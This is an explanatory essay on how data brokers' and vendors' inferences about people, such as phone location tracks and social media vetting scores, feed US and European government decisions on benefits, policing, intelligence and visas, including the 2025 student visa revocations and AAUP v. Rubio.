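# When companies' inferences about people become government decisions

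## What does it mean for a company's inference about a person to become a state decision?

Companies record what people do with their phones, bank cards and online accounts. From those records they compute inferences, which are conclusions the person never stated, such as where she lives, what she earns or whether she is likely to pay a bill. Governments buy inferences and the data behind them, and companies occasionally send them without being asked. Officials then use them when deciding whom to visit, whose benefits to stop, who may enter the country and whom to arrest.

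In an invented example, Ana works nights as a carer and receives housing benefit for her own flat. A free weather app logs her phone's location every few minutes. The app's owner sells the log to a data broker, a company that gathers personal data from many sources and sells it, usually without dealing with the people in its files. The broker's software detects that the phone stays still at 12 Mill Lane from ten at night until six in the morning, five nights a week. It links the phone to Ana's name through another file and records 12 Mill Lane as her home, though it is actually her patient's. The benefits agency buys the broker's addresses, compares them with the ones claimants have declared, and sends two officers to Mill Lane, who find Ana in the kitchen at half past five in the morning. A week later the agency suspends her benefit in a letter that gives only "residence not confirmed" as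 the reason.

The chain has five steps. Collection is the app logging positions. Inference is the broker's software turning those positions into a home address. The handoff is when a company's data or conclusion enters an official file or tool, here when the agency loads the broker's addresses. The official act is whatever the state then does, here the visit and the suspension. Challenge is Ana's attempt to undo the result, which means working back from the letter to the inference two steps earlier, where the mistake happened. Her lease may persuade a clerk to restore the benefit, but the broker's file will still list her at Mill Lane, and the next buyer will get the same entry.

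The phone in this story is recent, but data brokers have worked for law enforcement for more than two decades. The broker ChoicePoint became independent of the credit bureau Equifax in 1997, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Press reports listed in EPIC's *Consumer Cases* show that it was already serving the FBI in April 2001. *Big Brother's Little Helpers* (Hoofnagle, 2004) described a ChoicePoint website where police could get a dossier on almost any adult. The hunt for terrorists after September 2001 helped build a $1 billion industry, according to *Commercial Data Use by Law Enforcement Raises Questions about Accuracy, Oversight* (Duarte, 2006). Phone apps and social media platforms have since given brokers much more data to sell.

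### Four things a government can obtain

What crosses at the handoff varies, and so does the answer to who made the inference and who could put it right.

An agency may buy raw data, which in Ana's case would be the positions themselves. Its own analysts or software then draw the conclusion, and the agency could correct it if someone there has a reason to doubt it. The seller can truthfully say that it sold coordinates and never labeled any of them a home.

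An agency may also pay for a search tool over data that stays with the company. ODNI (2022), a report from outside advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, counts such licences as well as purchases as ways of acquiring "commercially available information", the agencies' term for data on open sale. An officer types a name and gets addresses, phone numbers and court records. Part of the inference happened before the query, during record matching, when the company's software decided which records from different sources describe the same person. The officer makes the rest of the inference when reading the result. Neither the company nor the agency has to tell the other when it corrects a mistake. The intelligence office of the US Department of Homeland Security told the advisers that a database of this kind lowers the risk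 of misidentification, because analysts can compare its entries with the department's own. That comparison helps when the two sources are independent, but brokers take much of their material from public records, so an error in a government file can come back through a broker and appear to be independent confirmation.

Officials have the least to do when a company gives them a finished score or match. A score ranks people by a model's estimate of how likely they are to be or do something, and a match is a claim that two files or two faces belong to one person. The company has made the whole inference, and only the company can recompute it. An official can overrule the result, but usually without seeing what produced it. There may also be no fact to check it against. Helen Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) compares a prediction of heart disease, which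 doctors can find by other means, with "rural everlasting", a label that brokers invented for older, less educated people of low net worth in the countryside. Ana can prove that she does not live at Mill Lane, but someone labelled "rural everlasting" can at most dispute the data behind the label.

Lastly, a company may report one of its own users when no official has asked about that person, because its staff or software judged a message or image to be evidence of a crime or a threat. The company both makes the inference and chooses who receives it. Because it holds the account, it is best placed to recheck the inference, but once the police have the report, a correction helps only if they act on it. The official US definition of commercially available information includes material that companies hand over "on their own initiative". ODNI's advisers did not examine such material, because they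 considered only what the general public can buy.

### Why purpose matters

Suppose the broker gets the home address right for 90 percent of phones. An advertiser who pays five dollars for a thousand showings wastes fifty cents on the hundred that reach the wrong household, and has little reason to complain. An agency that sends officers to a thousand addresses from the same file sends them to a hundred wrong homes, where someone may be detained overnight or lose a month's income. The broker loses nothing in either case, so it has no reason to raise its accuracy to 99 percent unless the agency demands it and pays for it.

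Function creep usually means the use of a system beyond its original purpose. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He formally defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. The change is imperceptible because each new use looks like a small extension of the one before, but together they amount to a different activity, which people would have argued about had anyone proposed it outright. Ana's positions went from forecasting to advertising to fraud control, and nobody had to justify either change.

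Governments do this with their own systems too. In the 1980s, Nissenbaum recalls, US officials could match lists of welfare recipients against lists of federal employees to find people who were claiming while on the payroll. Alarmed by the practice, Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988. *How tech powers immigration enforcement* (Stewart, Du and Turner Lee, 2025) gives a more recent example. The US border agency had used its phone app CBP One to grant nearly a million people immigration parole, a temporary permission to be in the country. In March 2025 the government relaunched the app as CBP Home, to encourage people to deport themselves.

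ODNI's advisers call the same thing mission creep, and say that a judgement of the privacy risk made when data is collected may not hold when the data is later used for another purpose. The amount of data makes this problem more serious. They observe that no government could have compelled billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had that effect, and a state that buys the data can track people without having compelled them.

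Not every reuse is wrong. Doctors report cases of infectious disease to health officials, sometimes against the patient's wishes, and most people would want them to. We need a test that distinguishes such reuse from Ana's case.

### Information in its context

Nissenbaum's test, contextual integrity, ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people gather and pass on information (*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, 2004). Her 2019 article specifies such a norm by five things: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves, which she calls the transmission principle. Consent, a judge's warrant and a sale are all examples of transmission principles. Privacy in her sense does not require secrecy, so tenants can show landlords their finances, and taxpayers can declare their earnings, without losing any.

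Ana's phone sends its position to the weather company in return for a local forecast. By the time the agency has her address, only one of the five elements is the same: the subject, Ana. The sender is now a broker, the recipient is a benefits agency, the information is a home address instead of a position, and the terms are those of a sale.

Under the theory, that is a violation at first sight. The final judgment also depends on the interests of the people affected, wider values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting. The agency has reason to check claims, because fraud uses up money meant for people in need, and claimants expect it to check. But people who learn that the benefits office gets data from a weather app may stop applying, much as patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away. Stewart and colleagues expect that immigrants may avoid federal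 agencies even for benefits to which they are entitled. A check that drives away eligible claimants works against the purpose of the benefit.

Nissenbaum argues that the rules for an inference do not follow from the rules for the data behind it. Companies claim that because they hold the data lawfully and may reason about it, they need no further permission for their conclusions; in the United States they also invoke the First Amendment. She compares the inference to a bomb made from fertiliser and diesel fuel, which nobody defends on the ground that both ingredients are harmless goods for sale. Nor does she hold that the strictest rule automatically extends back to every ingredient, so an inferred address needs a judgement of its own. She has also become more inclined to add the recipient's use of the information as a sixth item on her list, because a firm can get round restrictions on a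 data set by buying the company that holds it.

She concedes that the theory has a gap, and it affects the raw data that governments buy. The theory's norms depend on what data means, and a pair of coordinates has no meaning until someone identifies the place as a clinic or a bedroom. US intelligence agencies have separately reached a similar concern. ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) acknowledges that data people often think harmless can raise significant privacy concerns in bulk, once analysts apply tools such as artificial intelligence.

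### Many hands

When Ana asks who made the mistake, each party can honestly refer her to someone else. The app's location data was accurate. The broker sold a guess that was good enough for advertisers. The firm that built the agency's comparison tool can show that the tool flagged a mismatch, as the contract required. The officers went to the address on their sheet and found her there.

Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, and Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) extends it to machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. Developers now build on models that other companies trained, so a single component may itself be the work of many people. An error can enter with the choice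 of data and grow at a later stage. It is then hard to separate the maker's duty to state the limits of a component's use from the buyer's duty to check that the component fits its purpose. For example, it may be unclear whether the broker should have marked its addresses "for marketing only" or the agency should have asked whether they were.

Cooper and colleagues describe three further barriers. People treat errors as an unavoidable feature of the technology, or blame the computer as though it could be responsible, and vendors write their own liability out of the contract. Still, they regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve. In Ana's case, a record of where each address came from and how the broker arrived at it would have mostly solved it, but nobody was required to keep one.

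### Accountability as five tests

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and what he calls a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum might be a court or an oversight committee, and Cooper and colleagues add the people who suffered the harm. For someone at the far end of a chain like Ana's, it comes down to five things that an outsider can check:

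1. Notice: she learns that an inference about her played a part in the decision, and which company it came from.
2. Reasons: she learns what the inference was and how it led to the act, in enough detail to dispute it.
3. Correction: she has a way to get the error put right, in the company's file as well as the agency's.
4. An independent check: somebody with no stake in the decision can examine the inference and overturn the act.
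5. Payment: somebody other than the victim bears the cost of the harm.

Ana's letter does not give her notice, because it does not mention the broker. She cannot answer "residence not confirmed" without knowing that the finding is based on a phone record. The officers used the broker's file to decide where to look, and her job explains why she was there, so their visit was not an independent check. If she wins on appeal, she will recover the benefit but probably not the late fees on her rent.

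A person can be compensated before anyone has settled who is to blame. Cooper and colleagues point out that a legal system can make a party answerable without direct fault, for instance because it has the money or because it is the public body that bought the system. But people still need to be told about an inference, because they cannot ask for reasons or appeal if they do not know it exists, and the public cannot debate purchases it never hears about. ODNI published its first report on the intelligence agencies' data buying in September 2026. Two months later, in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) was still calling on Congress to require the same of federal law enforcement, whose officers make arrests.

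## How do governments come to hold advertising and location data?

Most phone location data on sale is a by-product of apps and advertising. A phone sends its location so that an app can work or an advertiser can decide what to show, and each company that receives the location can keep a copy and sell it. The data may pass through several companies before a government buys it, and the phone's user may not have heard of most of them.

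### From the phone to the agent's screen

Most app developers build in software development kits, ready-made packages of code that draw maps, count users or show adverts. Once a user gives a weather app access to her location, a kit inside the app can usually access it too and send it to the company that made the kit. Each report contains the time, the phone's coordinates and its advertising identifier, a resettable code that lets advertisers, and anyone who buys their data, recognise the same device over time. The developer gets the kit free or earns money by including it.

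Location data also leaks through real-time bidding, the auctions that decide which advert a person sees. When an app has a space to fill, it sends a request to an exchange, which passes it to many possible bidders. The request typically includes the phone's advertising identifier and model, the name of the app, and a location, either precise or roughly guessed from the internet address. Every bidder receives this data, including those that lose the auction. Exchanges generally forbid the losers to keep it for other purposes but have little means of checking. Registering as a bidder is fairly easy, according to *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface. An intelligence service could register through a shell company and get the data without dealing with a broker.

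Aggregators buy feeds of advertising and location data from many apps and exchanges, merge them and sort them by device identifier. This turns scattered reports into a record of each device's movements over months. Brokers sell these records to retailers, investors and governments. The aggregator and the broker are often the same firm.

Vendors also sell search tools for these tracks. Two of the best known are Locate X, from the American company Babel Street, and Webloc, created by the Israeli company Cobwebs, which is now part of the American firm Penlink. An agent draws a shape around a building on a map, picks some dates and gets a list of the devices that were inside. The agent can then choose a device to see where else it has been. The agent doesn't need a suspect to start a search, and a single search can return hundreds of people.

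### How a nameless device gets a name

Anyone holding this data can usually identify a device's owner from the places where the device spends its time. Sellers often describe the data as anonymous nonetheless, because it contains an advertising identifier instead of a name.

Suppose a device spends most nights in a block of flats and most weekdays, from eight to four, at a primary school. Its position is too imprecise to pick out one flat, and an address file lists 110 adults in the block. The town has 30,000 adults, 45 of whom work at the school. If where people lived were unrelated to where they worked, we would expect 109 × 45 ÷ 30,000, or about 0.16, of the other 109 residents to work there too. There is then about an 85 percent chance that none of them do, in which case comparing the address file with a staff list would leave one name. The true chance would be somewhat lower, since couples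 may share an employer and staff tend to live near their school. A third regular stop would settle most of the doubtful cases. If that stop is a church or a clinic, the buyer of the data also learns something about the person's faith or health.

The method assumes that people sleep at home and work by day, so for Ana, the night carer, it would also mistake her own flat for her workplace. Matching Mill Lane against an address file would then give the patient's name, not Ana's. A broker that names Ana correctly has instead used data from a shopping app where she typed her name and email. The app sent out the same advertising identifier, and record matching joined the two files. The address is still wrong, but the correct name makes it look more trustworthy.

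Resetting the identifier gives limited protection. If one identifier disappears on Tuesday and a new one starts appearing at the same place at night from Wednesday, software can link their location records.

Journalists have shown that people can be identified by name from real location data. Netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained 3.6 billion location points from a broker. According to Interface, which cites a US Justice Department memorandum, they built movement profiles of tens of thousands of security and military personnel, with details such as names, education, family circumstances and hobbies. Government agencies should find this easier because they have their own address files. But the journalists' work does not give an error rate, and neither does a search tool that returns a device and a probable home.

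### What American law enforcement has bought

Gilmore (2025) describes a data-searching technology that the US government had stopped funding by 2005 because of public concern about privacy. LexisNexis then bought the technology for more than $700 million, and the government is now one of the company's biggest customers.

Government purchases of phone location data came later. In February 2020 Byron Tau and Michelle Hackman reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had bought $190,000 of licences in 2018 from Venntel, a broker that sold phone locations to government. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had spent $1.1 million in September 2019 on three kinds of software, including Venntel subscriptions. These are small sums for agencies that spend billions a year, but the agencies got a lot of data for the money. The American Civil Liberties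 Union (ACLU) later obtained thousands of records from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of both agencies, according to Reason's *Intelligence Services Evade 4th Amendment by Paying for Your Data*. The ACLU counted about 113,654 location points from one three-day span in 2018, apparently from a single area of the Southwest.

An internal CBP privacy form, published by the news site 404 Media in 2026, shows where the agency got its data. According to Interface, the form covers an "AdID Efficacy Pilot" that ran from 2019 to 2021. CBP bought personal information directly from one broker and reached more through two commercial platforms, and the locations came from both software kits and advertising auctions. In 2023 an internal DHS report concluded that several parts of the department, including ICE, had broken federal law when they bought phone location histories. That law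 requires an agency to assess the privacy risks before it starts, so an agency can comply by writing the assessment and then continue buying.

In January 2026, ICE issued a request for information asking big data and advertising technology companies what they could supply, including data on individuals. The request did not commit ICE to a purchase, but ICE was already a Webloc customer, according to ABC News' *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026), so the request probably concerned how much more to buy.

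The FBI's position on buying location data has shifted, and its officials have described it in narrow terms. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then its director, testified that the bureau was not at that time buying location data derived from internet advertising. He said it had done so earlier for a national security pilot and now used a court-authorised process. In 2025 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, confirmed that the FBI did not buy "real time continuous location information", but that wording leaves open whether it buys records of past movements. Interface notes that the staff report also did not cover the FBI's use of some commercial tools, including those of Babel Street, which sells Locate X.

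On 18 March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, asked Wray's successor, Kash Patel, to commit the FBI to not buying Americans' location data. Patel made no such commitment. "We do purchase commercially available information that is consistent with the Constitution", he told the Senate Intelligence Committee, adding that it had produced valuable intelligence. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026), a fierce critique, treats this as an admission that the FBI buys location data. Patel's phrase covers much more than location, so it does not establish that on its own, but ABC News also lists the FBI among the agencies that still buy commercial location data. The Supreme Court has never decided whether such purchases need a warrant.

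#### Why the ATF gave up its contract

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces US gun laws, is a rare example of an agency that stopped buying location data. At a hearing in May 2026, its director, Robert Cekada, acknowledged under questioning from Michael Cloud, a Republican congressman from Texas, that the ATF had been buying location data on American phones. The bureau then told Cloud's and Wyden's offices that agents had run more than 300 searches in Webloc without a warrant, over 200 of them tied to active cases. By 26 June the ATF had cancelled the contract.

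Politicians from both parties pressed the ATF, and they could cite a specific number and a named tool. The bureau also had little to lose, since it regarded the purchase as a pilot. The most important factor may have been that Webloc had already caused trouble in a real investigation. In a case of suspected arson at a defence contractor's facility, a prosecutor and a judge both expressed concern about the data. According to Wyden and Cloud, the ATF then had to get a court order for bulk phone-tower records from the phone companies. An agency that builds criminal cases has limited use for a tool whose results may not hold up in court. That pressure is much weaker where the data leads to a deportation or an intelligence file and no prosecutor has to defend it in criminal court.

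The ATF said that Webloc "does not meet our needs" but did not concede the legal point, which leaves it free to buy something else. Penlink said it looked forward to continuing the relationship. The US military and police in Elk Grove, California, and Durham, North Carolina, still use Webloc.

### The intelligence agencies

Wyden also prompted the 2022 report by ODNI's panel of advisers. According to his office, he asked Avril Haines to review the spy agencies' purchases at her confirmation hearing to become Director of National Intelligence. She gave the panel 90 days, and it delivered the report, marked secret, on 27 January 2022. A partly declassified version became public in June 2023, after a freedom-of-information request from EPIC.

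According to EPIC's (2023) summary, the panel's main finding was that the intelligence agencies were collecting more and more commercial data, including location data, without knowing how much they held, of what types, or what they were doing with it. The agencies also had no common position on *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 case in which the Supreme Court required the government to get a warrant for phone company records of a suspect's past movements. CBS News quoted the panel as calling the data "increasingly powerful for intelligence and increasingly sensitive for individual privacy". The panel asked for more detailed rules but did not ask the agencies to stop collecting the data. Nextgov's *Spy agencies acquire commercial data with little coordination and few controls* (2023) concluded that the agencies had no intention of cutting back soon.

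Wyden had to use other leverage to get details. In December 2023 he blocked the nomination of the next head of the National Security Agency until the agency told him whether it bought sensitive data from brokers, as The Record reported. The following month he published the agency's response confirming that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic.

In May 2024, ODNI released a more detailed framework for commercial data. It sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, including records that reveal a person's pattern of life, such as a phone's location history. A signed policy, amended in February 2025, has since replaced the framework, according to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*. Agencies must assess and approve sensitive purchases, protect the data, and report to Congress every year and to the public every two years.

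ODNI's first public report, published in September 2026, is short. According to Sherman, it gives new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy but covers only some of the uses and spending, so readers cannot work out the programme's total cost or everything the data is for. The statistics also depend on each agency's own judgement of which data counts as sensitive.

### What European watchdogs can see

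Interface asked the bodies that oversee intelligence services in eleven democracies, nine in Europe plus Canada and the United States, about the same problem. Ten delegations answered a written questionnaire, and twelve oversight bodies (Germany has two) came to a workshop in May 2025. All but one delegation said that nobody tells them when a service signs a new data contract. None has binding power to delay or block one, and most may not tell the public how much their services buy. Most may inspect how services share data with partners, but none reported having done so for bought data. These answers are good evidence about the oversight bodies' powers but poor evidence about the volume of purchases, which those bodies mostly cannot see.

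The known cases come from journalists and the few watchdogs that have investigated. In April 2026, journalists at VSquare and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that at least three Hungarian intelligence services have used Webloc, an add-on to Penlink's Tangles, since 2022. Hungary also explored building its own version of Webloc. Austria's interior ministry has bought Tangles, but the government will not reveal whether it uses Webloc.

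The Dutch watchdog reported in 2024 that the country's intelligence services had acquired bulk datasets, most containing tens of millions of records, that came largely from companies' internal systems. Interface cites these datasets as an example of data that can stem from illegal leaks, so "commercially available" data may have been stolen before it was sold. Norway's watchdog found the intelligence service's purchases of metadata unlawful under the existing rules. The defence ministry responded by applying its procedures for openly available information, much as American agencies treat bought data as public.

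If a service only searches data that a company keeps, it may be unable to guarantee that a person's records are deleted when the law requires it. An inspector who asks for a list of the service's databases may never learn about the company's. Interface therefore wants a compulsory inventory that covers the company's databases too.

### The case for buying

Speed is one reason agencies give. The FBI told the oversight board's staff that its employees can enter search terms directly into commercial tools instead of visiting many websites one by one. Agencies using a location tool also avoid having to apply to a court. In the arson case, the ATF later obtained comparable evidence by court order, so Webloc had mainly let it search without first applying for one.

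The agencies' argument about foreign threats is harder to dismiss. ODNI's advisers worried that losing certain datasets could weaken the United States against foreign adversaries. Tau and Hackman's sources also described a success, in which phone data showed devices moving through what turned out to be a smugglers' tunnel from Mexico to a closed KFC restaurant in Arizona. Some uses do not involve looking up individuals. A review of Britain's surveillance law noted that the intelligence services train models on commercially curated data to learn its overall structure.

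Agencies also argue that they are buying only what any company could buy. Senator Wyden's office sees that open availability as a danger, since brokers who will sell to anyone can sell the movements of American officials to foreign governments. The US government has partly accepted this. An executive order of February 2024 gave the Justice Department authority to prohibit sales of sensitive data to "countries of concern", so the market is no longer legally open to everyone. Officials now have to explain why a sale that is too dangerous for one government is harmless for another, and they have to base their answer on the controls that the buyer applies.

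Buying data also creates risks for the agency. Interface warns that a company hosting a search tool may be able to tell from analysts' queries what a service is interested in, and could pass that on. Data the agency holds can also leak. In November 2026 the CIA and ODNI confirmed a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open-source material (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). Such material can include vendors' data that is highly revealing when combined with other datasets, according to a New York Times report summarised in Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026). ODNI has also been planning a single portal where all the spy agencies could search commercial data, including locations from mobile adverts, according to contract documents reported by The Intercept (2025). The portal would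 make the agencies' searches easier to log and audit, but it would also let an intruder search for the data in one place.

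## How are social media posts used to grant, refuse or revoke visas?

Social media posts look easier for officials to interpret than location records because people state their opinions in them. Immigration officials therefore practise social media vetting, which means examining a person's posts, contacts or accounts before or after making a decision about that person. Private parties supply much of what the officials use. Companies sell software that finds people's accounts and labels the contents, and contractors read the results. In 2025, an anonymous website supplied many of the names of students whom federal analysts investigated over the Gaza protests.

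### Account names on visa forms

The practice grew after December 2015, when a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The wife, Tashfeen Malik, had come to the United States on a fiancée visa. Two weeks after the attack, James Comey, then director of the FBI, said the couple had discussed jihad in private messages, correcting early press reports that Malik had praised it openly online before officials approved her visa. Officers reading her public posts would probably have found nothing. DHS nonetheless set up a task force and ran pilot schemes to screen applicants' accounts.

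In February 2017 the department's Inspector General, its internal auditor, reported that the pilots lacked criteria for measuring performance, so nobody could tell whether they had worked well enough to expand. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides applications for green cards, work permits and naturalisation, had tried software that looked for applicants' accounts automatically, and concluded that staff searching by hand did better. In a briefing for the incoming Trump administration, USCIS said that in several pilots the accounts had shown no clear link to a security concern, even for applicants whom other checks had flagged.

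The government expanded its collection of account names anyway. In December 2016, CBP had begun asking visitors from visa waiver countries for their account names, as an optional question. In May 2019, the State Department made the question compulsory on nearly all visa forms. Applicants must list the names they have used over the past five years on about twenty platforms. The department expected the change to affect about 15 million people a year.

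An account name makes it much easier to match records to a person. A search for "Maria Lopez" returns thousands of people, but an officer who has the account an applicant declared can go straight to her posts, photographs and contacts and attach them to her passport number.

Travellers can get into trouble for what their contacts post. In August 2019 Ismail Ajjawi, a 17-year-old Palestinian refugee living in Lebanon, landed in Boston with a valid visa to start at Harvard. By his account, a border officer searched his phone and laptop and shouted at him about political posts his friends had written. CBP cancelled his visa and put him on a plane. He was let in ten days later, after Harvard and others intervened, but most applicants have no university to help them.

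DHS also wanted a compulsory question on its own forms. In 2021 the White House office that reviews federal forms refused because the department had not shown that the information was of practical use. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported on internal documents obtained by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University. The State Department kept the question even though, according to the documents, intelligence officials had judged that the account names added nothing of value to screening visa applicants for terrorism.

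### The plan to predict who would contribute

President Trump's 2017 travel ban orders called for a way to assess whether an applicant would be a "positively contributing member of society". That June ICE told technology companies that it wanted software to make this assessment continuously, using social media and other sources, and to predict who intended to commit crimes or acts of terrorism. It expected the software to produce at least 10,000 leads a year for investigators.

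In November, 54 computer scientists and other researchers asked DHS to abandon the idea. Software learns to predict a trait from examples already labeled with the answer, and nobody has a list of immigrants labeled as contributors or not. A company would have to choose stand-ins, such as income or criticism of American foreign policy, and the results would look objective even though they reflected those choices. Terrorism can be defined, but so few visitors commit it that even an accurate model would flag mostly innocent people.

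ICE dropped the predictive software in May 2018 and said it would hire contractors' staff to do the vetting instead. This removed the problem of prediction, but it was still hard to define what to look for. That difficulty returned in August 2025, when USCIS told its officers to weigh "anti-Americanism". Human reviewers, too, have no agreed set of examples to learn from.

### What the commercial tools return

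Contracts and privacy forms show which tools officials have had, and marketing shows what the companies say the tools can do, but none of these sources shows how often the tools are right.

Giant Oak Search Technology (GOST), sold by Giant Oak, searches the open web for each name on an analyst's list and ranks the people by a score for how well the results fit the buyer's concern. Documents that 404 Media published in 2023 show that ICE used it to find posts "derogatory" to the United States, so an opinion could raise a person's score. DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023), an internal form for deciding how much privacy review a system needs, lists three ICE users: a counterterrorism unit, the Visa Security Program, and the Office of Professional Responsibility, which oversees the integrity and safety of ICE's own workforce. According to the form, the targets are non-US persons, but their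 associates may be citizens or permanent residents.

A ranking determines whose files an analyst reads. Suppose an analyst loads 1,000 visa holders into a system that ranks them, and has time to read 50 files. If a student who translates angry headlines for a blog ranks 12th and a careful extremist who posts nothing ranks 900th, the analyst will open the student's file already expecting to find something, and won't open the extremist's.

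Babel Street, the company behind Locate X, also sells Babel X. According to a CBP privacy document that the news site Motherboard published in 2023, an officer can enter a name, email address or phone number and get back posts, internet addresses, employment history and advertising identifiers. In some cases the tool can link a person's posts to a Social Security number and to location data. This use is documented and covers American citizens as well as refugees. Babel Street also offers labels for the sentiment of a post and the likely intent of its writer. To label sentiment, software guesses the post's tone by comparing its words with examples that people have marked as positive or negative. To label intent, it has to guess what the writer plans to do, which is much harder.

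People also misread posts. In 2012, border officers in Los Angeles turned back Leigh Van Bryan, a British tourist who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", by which he meant partying. The officers made this mistake even though they could question him face to face, which software that screens posts cannot do.

ShadowDragon's SocialNet starts from one account, email address or phone number and maps whatever connects to it, such as accounts on other platforms and people who follow or reply. The company advertises more than 200 sources. A connection may be a friendship, a shared class or an argument, and Ajjawi's experience suggests that an officer can hold it against a traveler.

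Zignal Labs sells software that monitors public posts as they appear, sorts them by subject and place, and alerts its customers. ICE is paying $5.7 million for it, according to Roth's *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon*, which draws on federal records found by The Lever. Zignal advertises that it processes eight billion posts a day, but that figure doesn't show how many of its alerts are useful. Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) lists both SocialNet and Zignal among ICE's tools.

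### The student visas of 2025

Within ten days of taking office in January 2025, President Trump signed two orders on which the later cases depend. One made it policy to protect Americans from foreigners who "espouse hateful ideology", and the other called for using all available legal tools against antisemitic harassment and violence. On 6 March the State Department launched "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of students it considered supporters of Hamas. Officials told Axios that artificial intelligence would review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of students.

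Testimony at the trial of *AAUP v. Rubio*, a suit by the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association, later described a more manual process. Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official at ICE's investigations branch, testified that he had moved analysts from other work, including counterterrorism, into a "tiger team" to write reports on student protesters. They worked through more than 5,000 names from Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous operators publish profiles of students and academics they accuse of hating the United States, Israel or Jews. Hatch said many of the names the team examined, perhaps most, came from the site, though other sources also supplied leads.

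The team wrote between 100 and 200 reports from those names, setting aside at least 96 percent of the list. Hatch testified that the analysts did not treat Canary Mission as an authority and independently verified the information they used. They could confirm that a student had signed a letter or attended a protest. But deciding whether that amounted to antisemitism or support for terrorism required judgement, and Canary Mission had already made that judgement when it chose whom to profile.

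The reports went through ICE to the State Department, which decided on the visas. John Armstrong, the senior official in its consular bureau, could not recall any formal guidance on what counted as antisemitism for this purpose. The case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, shows how little evidence the department needed. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper urging the university to recognise genocide in Gaza and divest from companies tied to Israel, and Canary Mission had profiled her. According to the *Washington Post*, an internal State Department memo found that DHS had produced no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. The department revoked her visa anyway, using the Secretary of State's general discretion. Masked agents arrested her in the street on 25 March, and she spent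 six weeks in detention before a federal judge ordered her release.

In the same weeks, ICE ran some 1.3 million student records through an FBI crime database, a check that did not involve social media posts. It got about 6,400 matches and ended the student status of thousands of people, some over minor or dismissed charges, then reversed those decisions in late April after students sued across the country. Speech accounts for a small part of the year's student visa revocations. In August, the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas and attributed 200 to 300 of those revocations to support for terrorism.

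### What the court held in AAUP v. Rubio

Judge William Young ruled for the associations on 30 September 2025, after a nine-day trial. He held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as everyone else. He found that the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security had used their immigration powers against a few pro-Palestinian speakers so that others with the same views would stop speaking.

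That finding changes how to judge the accuracy of the names. Arresting the author of a student article is a failure if the programme is meant to find terrorists, but if it is meant to frighten other authors, the arrest serves that purpose and a more accurate list would hardly help.

In January 2026 Judge Young ordered a narrow remedy. If the government changes the immigration status of a noncitizen who belonged to one of the suing associations, a court is to presume retaliation unless the government proves a proper reason. The order did not protect students outside the associations. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Clayton and Jude, 2026), a government brief filed in a different case in March 2026, cites the September opinion for the point that officials had not used any surveillance technology or screening programme to find three permanent residents they acted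 against, among them the Columbia protester Mahmoud Khalil. That helps the government answer the charge of automated mass surveillance, but it does not change the role the private website played.

### Public profiles and private accounts

While these cases were under way, the State Department made social media checks routine for new applicants. In a cable of 25 March 2025, it told consular officers to refer certain student and exchange visitor applicants for a compulsory check. In a second cable, on 30 May, it started a trial with applicants headed for Harvard. It told officers to ask these applicants to make their accounts public, and to consider whether having a private account or no online presence affected their credibility.

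On 18 June the department extended the public-profile instruction to all student and exchange applicants, including people already in the country who needed a new visa. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, notes that officers were also told to look for signs of hostility. In December the department added applicants for H-1B visas, which cover specialised jobs, and their dependants. It added more categories on 30 March 2026.

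According to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, USCIS also announced a special vetting unit on 5 December 2025, and in February 2026 it gained approval to collect social media account names from people applying to change their immigration status. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Will Collect Social Media Handles from Legal Immigrants* (2026) notes that the approval lasts one year, so the agency will soon have to justify the question again. DHS failed to justify it in 2021. *The Government's Unexplained Reversal on Social Media Disclosure Requirements* (Morrow, 2026) argues that the public has a right to know why the government adopted such rules. In December 2025, CBP proposed making its own social media question compulsory for visa-waiver travellers too.

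Officials have also acted on single posts. After the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the State Department told consular officers to take "appropriate action" over foreigners' comments on the killing. In October, the department announced that it had revoked six people's visas for such remarks.

### Is a visa a privilege, and are the posts public?

The State Department defends these practices by saying that a visa "is a privilege, not a right", that every visa decision is a national security decision, and that officers read only what anyone can read.

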